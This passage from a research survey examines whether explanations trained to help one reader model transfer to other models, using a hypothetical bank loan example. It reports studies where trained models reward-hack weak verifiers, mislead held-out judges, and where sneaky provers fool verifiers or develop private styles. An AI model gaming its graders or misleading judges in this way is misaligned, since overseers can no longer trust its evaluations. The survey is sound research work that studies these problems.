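Training with either Qwen reader improved the Qwen source, while training with the Llama reader of about the same size left it slightly worse than training with no reader. The reader's model family should matter less than this if the reward measured only how clear the reasoning was, but differences of two or three points between training runs could also be due to chance. When both source and reader were Llama models, the reward lowered single-attempt accuracy from 50.0% to 45.0% and raised the accuracy of the most common answer from 59.8% to 63.4%. No experiment tested one of these readers on texts from a source trained with another.

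It is also unclear what the source learns from the reward. Cheng and colleagues distinguish several ways a model may succeed with another's partial reasoning: it may copy an answer already in the text, build on the steps, or rely mostly on its own ability. The source gets the same reward in all three cases. It could raise its reward by stating its answer earlier, since the cut often comes late in the text, and Lee and colleagues report no check for this. In a test with new readers, such leakage would look like excellent transfer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) also suggests using partial reasoning that transfers as a training signal, but does not try it.

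### A larger student

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a teacher with one student and then used its explanations for a larger one. The teacher, based on Qwen2.5-7B, receives a problem together with its solution and only has to explain how to get from one to the other. During training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student reads the explanation, and the reward has two parts:

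reward = (how probable the solution is to the student) − λ × (how unexpected the explanation is to the student)

Without the second part, the teacher could earn a high reward by repeating the solution. The penalty compares the probability the teacher assigns to each step when given the solution with the probability the student assigns without it. A step that makes sense only if you already know the answer therefore lowers the reward. The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts.

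This is a neat defence against leakage, but it also favours phrases and steps that this student would have produced itself. Cetin and colleagues found that explanations by DeepSeek-R1 scored badly when they mentioned using a calculator or contained jokes, habits they attribute to the data behind DeepSeek's models. Relying on a calculator is a real flaw when the student has none, but a joke may be harmless and score badly only because it is unusual for a Qwen model.

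The final students trained on the explanations, rather than just reading them, and then solved new problems without help. The table shows their average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a set of graduate-level science questions. The baseline is explanations that DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, wrote for the same problems and that others had cleaned up.

| Student | Explanations | Before training | After R1's explanations | After the trained teacher's |
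|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 39.2% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17,000 | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,000 | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The 32-billion-parameter student had no part in the teacher's training, yet it gained more than the small one. With 17,000 explanations, its normalised gain was 0.43, compared with 0.17 for the small student. The large student also learned much more from R1's explanations, so most of that difference is not due to the teacher's training, and the teacher's lead over R1 is a better measure. With 1,000 explanations, the lead was 5.1 points for the small student and 5.8 for the large one. With 17,000, it was 2.9 and 1.8. The lead carried over to a student more than four times as large, although single AIME problems account for much of the smaller differences.

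Cetin and colleagues also checked whether the reward predicts how much a student learns. Before any reinforcement learning, they had the teacher write 16 explanations per problem, ranked them by reward and trained a new 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on each rank. The correlation between rank and the students' results was over 0.89. So when the student is the same kind of model as the training reader, explanations that help a model reading them also tend to help a model trained on them. All the students in these comparisons are Qwen2.5 models, so the results support transfer across sizes within a family but do not test transfer between families.

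### A critic with a new partner

The clearest test with another model family comes from programming. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to explain what is wrong with a program and how to fix it. The reader is the model that wrote the program and then revises it. The critic earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

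During training, the critic and the reader were both Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the reader stayed fixed. The critic first learned from examples it had written with access to the test results, then by reinforcement learning without that access. Xie and colleagues then paired the trained critic with a new reader, GPT-4o, which was not used in training. The table gives the share of programs that pass all tests after one revision, averaged over five runs. The effect of training is the difference in this share between the trained critic and the same model before training.

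| Benchmark | Qwen, untrained critic | Qwen, trained critic | Effect (points) | GPT-4o, untrained critic | GPT-4o, trained critic | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 8.4% | 11.8% | +3.4 | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.1% | 33.2% | +1.1 | 35.4% | 33.4% | −2.0 |
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 78.8% | +1.0 | 76.7% | 77.8% | +1.2 |
| Average | 39.5% | 41.3% | +1.8 | 44.1% | 44.8% | +0.7 |

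On average, GPT-4o got a little over a third of the benefit that Qwen, the training reader, got. After five revisions, the average effect was 4.5 points for Qwen and 2.1 for GPT-4o, or just under half. The results differed sharply between benchmarks. Most of the benefit carried over on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. On LiveCodeBench, training made the critic less useful to GPT-4o, although GPT-4o still did slightly better with the trained critic than with none (33.4% against 32.3%).

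Xie and colleagues conclude that the critic generalises well to other models, and emphasise that a weaker model can guide a stronger one. The first claim is too strong, because the result reverses on one of three benchmarks. The second holds for CodeContests, where GPT-4o's score rose from 20.6% without a critic to 23.0% with the trained critic, and to 25.5% after five revisions.

GPT-4o and Qwen also each revised their own programs, so the comparison changes both the reader and the mistakes the critic had to find. The reversal on LiveCodeBench could mean that GPT-4o used the critiques less effectively, or that the critic had learned to find Qwen's typical errors and missed GPT-4o's. Giving both models the same program and critique would distinguish between these explanations.

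### Ways to avoid fitting one reader

Training with several readers is the obvious remedy, but each of the six studies used one reader at a time. The results would depend on how the readers' gains were combined. Suppose one explanation gives three readers normalised gains of 0.9, 0 and 0, and another gives each of them 0.25. Rewarding the average favours the first (0.30 against 0.25), although it helps only one reader. Rewarding the lowest gain favours the second, but a single reader too weak to use any explanation would keep that reward at zero. Pal and colleagues took a different approach that involves no training, in which several models write a text together sentence by sentence.

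Some evidence supports resetting the reader. Kirchner and colleagues started every round with a fresh verifier, trained it on solutions from all earlier rounds, and then trained new sneaky provers to attack it. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool. After the first round, no attack on a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power succeeded within 8,000 steps. But the collection of misleading solutions also grew with each reset, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made the verifiers more robust.

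A fresh reader that trains on the source's texts can still learn a private code from them. Kirchner and colleagues found signs of this. In early rounds, the helpful and sneaky provers wrote so differently that a very small model could tell almost perfectly which had written a solution. A verifier can then judge solutions by style and ignore the mathematics, which would be no use to a reader who doesn't know the two styles. By the last round, the small model did little better than chance, but with a different reward formula, which put the prover's role before convincingness, the styles stayed easy to tell apart throughout. Rotating among existing models that never train on the texts would avoid this problem, but none of the six studies tried it.

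The evidence for paraphrasing is only indirect. Cetin and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter teacher the usual way, by rewarding correct answers, and used its reasoning to prepare a student for further reinforcement learning. The student ended up averaging 38.6% with the raw texts, 40.8% with no preparation, and 43.9% with texts that GPT-4.1-mini had tidied up. An outside model can therefore make reasoning much more usable, but it may have done so by improving the structure rather than removing quirks, and the student was again a Qwen model. A stricter version, so far only proposed, would paraphrase every explanation before the reader sees it during training, so that a source could gain nothing from exact wording.

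Keeping one model family for testing only, as Xie and colleagues did with GPT-4o, can reveal when a text is fitted to its training reader, although it does not prevent this. Two of the other studies could add such a test with little effort. Lee and colleagues have trained sources with a Qwen reader and with a Llama reader, and Hase and Potts have done so with a Qwen simulator and with a DeepSeek one. In each study, both readers could score both sets of texts. If texts trained with Qwen help Qwen more than DeepSeek, and texts trained with DeepSeek help DeepSeek more, the difference can't be due to one simulator being better at the task. Hase and Potts have published their code with a small version of the experiment, which costs about $6 and takes two and a half hours.

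## When is poor transfer evidence of overfitting?

Suppose the bank trains its loan model to write explanations that help reader A, and the explanations raise A's accuracy by 20 points but leave reader B's unchanged. The explanations may fit A's quirks, but B would also gain nothing if it were too weak to use any explanation, or if it could already predict the loan model well. There is similar uncertainty about the programming critic, whose training helped Qwen but not GPT-4o on one benchmark.

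Overfitting is something that training does to an explanation. Two gains measured after training can't show what the training changed.

### Other reasons why a reader may not benefit

Some readers do badly with every explanation of a certain kind. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception among the four readers that Poché and colleagues tested with text classifiers. It was less accurate with each of five prompts that contained explanations than with the matching prompts that did not, and four of these losses were significant. The researchers had not trained the explanations on any reader, but they had picked the explanation methods by their scores with Qwen-3.5-9B, another of the four, which is a mild form of tuning. However, among methods that mark influential words, the winner led by at most 0.4 points, and Llama still did worse with those explanations than without them. Llama was also the weakest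 of the four readers, which is a likelier cause of its losses than the tuning.

A strong reader may have less to gain from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked a weaker and a stronger language model to predict how three other models would answer yes-or-no questions. Chains of thought raised the weaker reader's accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points and the stronger reader's by 15. Hong and Roth attribute the difference to the stronger reader's better predictions without explanations. On questions that came with background facts, those predictions were right 62.7% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the weaker reader.

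That can't be the whole reason, because a reader at 62.7% could still gain 37 points. Random guessing would get half of these questions right, so the weaker reader's 40.5% suggests that it often declined to answer, which the test apparently allowed. The explanations may have helped it partly by making it more willing to answer.

Missing background knowledge, such as what "rule 12" means, is easier to check for. The regulator could give every reader the relevant page of the bank's lending manual, with and without the explanation. If the explanation then helps B as much as A, B lacked only the background.

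The layout of the prompt can also affect scores. Poché and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B the same information in two layouts. The older one listed all the example texts, then the explanations, then the classifier's predictions, and asked for 20 new predictions at once. The newer one kept each example together with its prediction and explanation, and asked for one prediction at a time. The newer layout significantly raised the scores for eight of ten types of prompt and lowered them for one. The effect also varied between datasets, with 26 significant differences in favour of the new layout and seven in favour of the old. If a developer settles on a layout while working with reader A, reader B's poor result may be due to the layout rather than the explanations. Testing both readers with both layouts would show whether it is.

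Inaccurate explanations can help weak readers and harm strong ones. Suppose two readers blindly follow explanations that imply the right prediction 70% of the time. Both end up at 70% accuracy, which is a gain of 10 points for a reader that started at 60% and a loss of 10 for one that started at 80%. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and tested the explanations on five readers. The explanations were confident but often wrong, and they helped the weaker readers and hurt the stronger ones.

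The difference between reader models may also be noise. Poché and colleagues compared ten methods of marking influential words, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant. If another reader model had ranked the ten in reverse order, that would have been very weak evidence of overfitting.

### What overfitting looks like during training

The causes above (Reader B's weakness, its prior knowledge or a prompt that suits it poorly) stay the same throughout training. Measuring the gains repeatedly during training therefore separates these causes from overfitting much better than a single test at the end.

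In this invented example, the bank trains its explanations on reader A for four rounds. Readers A, B and C are equally accurate without explanations, and D is a much smaller model. The figures are percentage-point gains on questions not used in training.

| Explanations | A (training reader) | B | C | D (weak reader) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 14 | 12 | 13 | 2 |
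| After round 2 | 18 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| After round 3 | 22 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| After round 4 | 25 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The first row is the control, because the loan model wrote those explanations before A had influenced them. B and C gained about as much from them as A did, so B and C can use such explanations, have room to improve, know enough about lending and can handle the prompt. D gained almost nothing from these explanations, so its low gain after training is not evidence of overfitting.

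In the first two rounds, A, B and C all benefit, so the explanations are getting better in general. After that, A gains another 7 points while B loses 5 and C loses 3. The readers, questions and prompt have not changed, so changes in the explanations must be the cause. Over all four rounds, training adds 15 points for A and nothing for B or C. Someone who tested only the finished explanations would see gains of 25, 8 and 10 points for A, B and C, and might conclude that the training had partly transferred.

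A drop in B's gain is stronger evidence of overfitting than a plateau. If B's gain had stayed at 13, B might have reached the limit of what it could extract from a text while A continued to improve. A drop means the explanations have lost something B could use before.

The test needs enough questions to detect such changes. If two versions of the explanations lead to different results on 200 of 1,000 questions, the change in a reader's gain has a standard error of about 1.4 points. B's loss of 5 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, while C's loss of 3 is borderline. How well a reader predicts without explanations doesn't affect the comparison, because it is the same for both versions and cancels out.

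A developer who used this table to stop after round 2 would need a new held-out reader for the final score.

### The closest real cases

None of the studies of trained explanations in the previous section tracked held-out readers of equal ability in this way. The closest measurements come from models that judge answers to users' questions.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. A verifier model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward depended on how many the verifier counted as met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers, but its judgments did not affect training.

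With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the reward rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to count as met, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better verifier, this share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. Answers also got worse on a separate medical benchmark, where the model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

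This is close to the pattern in the invented table, but the panel was much more capable than GPT-4o-mini. The trained model may have exploited quirks of GPT-4o-mini or flaws that any weak verifier has. The verifiers' errors suggest the second explanation, because GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as GPT-OSS-120B, but of the same types and in nearly the same proportions. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Testing the answers on a held-out verifier about as capable as GPT-4o-mini would have shown whether they fitted that one model or weak models in general.

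Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a clearer decline. They trained small judges to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120b, then trained chat models to get high scores from the small judges. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, their scores for the chat models kept rising while those from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Here too, the held-out judge was larger than the training judge.

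### When good transfer proves little

An explanation can also appear to work for many readers when it has contributed almost nothing. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for concept explanations of text classifiers. A concept explanation identifies patterns in the classifier's internal activations, labels each one with the words that trigger it most, and shows how strongly each pattern counts for or against each class. The reader sees a description of the task and 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, then predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts. Explanations may accompany the description and the first 20 texts but not the new ones, where they could give away the answer. The classifier is wrong on half of the texts.

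Three readers, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, ranked six types of concept explanation and a baseline without explanations in almost the same order. The Spearman correlations between their rankings work out at 0.93 to 0.96, which looks like very good rank transfer. But when GPT-4o-mini could see the real class names, it scored about the same with and without explanations. The researchers suspected that it was ignoring the explanations and classifying the texts itself.

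*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché et al., 2026) replicates *ConSim* and examines this suspicion. It uses newer readers and six datasets, and also tests lists of influential words and written rationales as explanations. Concept methods ranked broadly as they did in *ConSim*, and the benefits were again small. Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 averaged between 64% and 68% with or without explanations. Concept explanations generally added one to three points, and rationales did not reliably help any of the three models.

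The content of the explanations made surprisingly little difference. In one task, the classifier sorted short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method described the dentist class with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave only "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Qwen-3.5-9B averaged 71.2% with either method's explanations.

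#### Matching the classifier's mistakes without seeing them

The most revealing prompt contained only the task description and the names of the classes. It had no explanations and no examples of the classifier's predictions, yet readers scored above 70% with it on several datasets. Because the classifier is right on half of the texts and wrong on the other half, the score is

score = ½ × (share of its correct answers matched + share of its mistakes matched)

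The score averages the share of the classifier's correct answers that the reader matches and the share of its mistakes that the reader matches. A reader that always gave the true class would match every correct answer and no mistakes, so it would score 50%. To score 70%, the reader must match at least 40% of the mistakes, although it has no information about the classifier. Both models would probably label a surgeon as a physician if the biography reads like a physician's.

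A researcher who tested only prompts with explanations could easily have mistaken the scores near 70% and the 85% agreement between Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 for evidence that the explanations worked for all three.

Poché and colleagues conclude that the readers' predictions depend mainly on prior knowledge of the task, but add that this doesn't prove the readers did not use the explanations. The clearest gains came on a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge is less useful. Telling the reader to imitate another classifier, even when the two disagreed, did not help and generally lowered the reader's score.

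#### Explanations that reveal the labels

*ConSim* tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so the reader has to work out what each label stands for. Explanations then helped GPT-4o-mini much more, but they can help by revealing the hidden names. Poché and colleagues showed this in 2026 with the baseline described earlier, which gives only the real names. The baseline beat no explanation by 13.8 points when the names were hidden, but by only 0.2 when they were visible. With the names hidden, it also beat the best real explanation method by 2.2 points.

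Hiding the names inside the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because a word like "teeth" also reveals the dentist class. The methods in *ConSim* differed most clearly when the names were hidden, so the three readers may have agreed partly on which explanations revealed the names.

Poché and colleagues recommend using several readers, favouring more capable ones, including more of the target's mistakes, and adding a label-revealing baseline. Researchers should also repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, report effect sizes as well as significance, and choose new or difficult tasks that readers can't solve from prior knowledge.

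The reader models tested had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models, or models that reason first, might use the explanations better.

#### Readers that share the same errors

Held-out readers from different developers are less independent than they seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model (90.5%), although 98.4% of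 the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

If the loan model makes an error that most language models would make, most readers will predict it regardless of the explanation. Adding more strong readers will then make the result look more general without adding much evidence.

Training can also produce text that misleads models not used in training. Liu and colleagues found that chat models trained with reasoning judges produced outputs that misled GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training, into giving them very high scores. Mahmoud and colleagues found a related problem even with their better verifier. Held-out judges that used the list of criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges that assessed overall quality without the list preferred the untrained model's. The judges with the list shared the verifier's criteria, so they missed whatever the criteria left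 out.

### Controls

The table lists seven controls, the rival cause each one tests, and the result that would rule that cause out.

| Control | Rival cause | Result that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The reader already predicts well | Its unaided accuracy leaves plenty of room to improve |
| Another input's explanation | Any text of this style or length changes the reader's guesses | The gain disappears |
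| An explanation from a different target | The gain comes from facts about the case | The target's own explanation helps more |
| A paraphrase | The reader responds to particular wording | The gain remains |
| A label-revealing baseline | The explanation only gives away the answer | The real explanation does better |
| A reader of the same ability from another family | The held-out reader is too weak | It gains as much as the training reader from untrained explanations |
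| Items on which the target errs | The reader solves the task itself | The explanations raise accuracy on these items too |

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) gives an example of swapping explanations. The researchers trained a model to judge which of eight claims a written rationale supported. To check that the model was using the content, they paired each rationale with a random claim. Accuracy fell to between 9% and 17%, close to the 12.5% expected by chance. It would have stayed high if the model had relied on the rationales' general style. The equivalent for the loan model would be to explain one applicant's refusal with the text about another. If reader A still gains, it is responding to something all the explanations share, such as their length.

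Explanations from a different target need a similar comparison. Hong and Roth swapped chains of thought between targets and kept most of the gain. If training raises A's gain equally with explanations from the loan model and from another bank's model, A has probably learned nothing specific to the loan model.

A paraphrase is useful only if it keeps the content. In the same study, GPT-5-mini gained far less from a fluent paraphrase of the selected evidence than from the key sentence in a fixed template. This drop may not reflect dependence on exact wording, because nobody had tuned the template on GPT-5-mini and the rewriting may have removed facts the reader needed. The safest approach is to paraphrase the trained and untrained explanations in the same way. If the trained ones lose much more of their gain, they probably depend more on wording.

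The other controls also need a baseline from untrained explanations, which cannot be overfitted. A control's effect on the gain is evidence of overfitting only if that effect is different for trained explanations.

Two models with the same number of parameters may differ greatly in ability, so unaided accuracy on the test questions is a better guide for matching readers. The gain from untrained explanations is better still, since it measures how well a reader uses explanations. On items the target gets wrong, the gain is more informative than accuracy because a reader can match many of the target's errors without any explanation, as the prompt with only class names showed.

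### Is it a fault to write for one reader?

People adapt what they say to their listeners. A doctor uses terms with a colleague that a patient would not understand, and we don't call that overfitting. One of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of good communication, which Hong and Roth used to design their test questions, is to give as much information as the conversation requires and no more. A reader that knows the lending manual doesn't need an explanation that repeats rule 12. If training on that reader removes the debt limit from the explanation, the loan model has arguably learned to write for its audience.

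We can tell tailoring from overfitting by restating the explanation for another reader and checking whether its content is still true and useful. For example, "The applicant fails rule 12" becomes "Her debt payments exceed 40% of her income". If that is the real reason for the refusal, reader B, who doesn't have the manual, can now predict that a higher salary might change the decision. The original sentence was a good explanation for a reader with the manual, but B needed it restated.

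Restating an explanation honestly removes any private code. If A has learned to take "The applicant has a steady income" as a sign of refusal, an honest restatement would be "Her income is regular." That may be true, but it gives B no reason to expect a refusal, because only A has learned that association. If padding is what makes A predict refusals, there is nothing to restate.

The restated content also has to be true of the target. *Self-CTRL* gives the example of a model whose stated rule is to refuse a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Anyone can reword this rule, give it to another reader and test it on new requests. If the model also refuses requests without that word, the explanation is false, however many readers understand it.

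In practice, another language model would have to restate the explanation, and it might add information of its own. The regulator could give it the lending manual and the original explanation, but not the decisions that B has to predict. As a control, the same model would also write an explanation from the manual and the application alone. Only the amount by which the restatement helps B more than this control does can come from the original explanation.

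This test would still leave some cases unclear. If a restatement helps B less than the original helped A, the translator might have missed something, or part of A's gain might have come from a quirk. And if the bank's explanations only go to reader A, a text that B can't use may do no harm. For the regulator, an explanation that works only after translation is still a practical problem, but a different problem from an explanation that has no useful information to translate.
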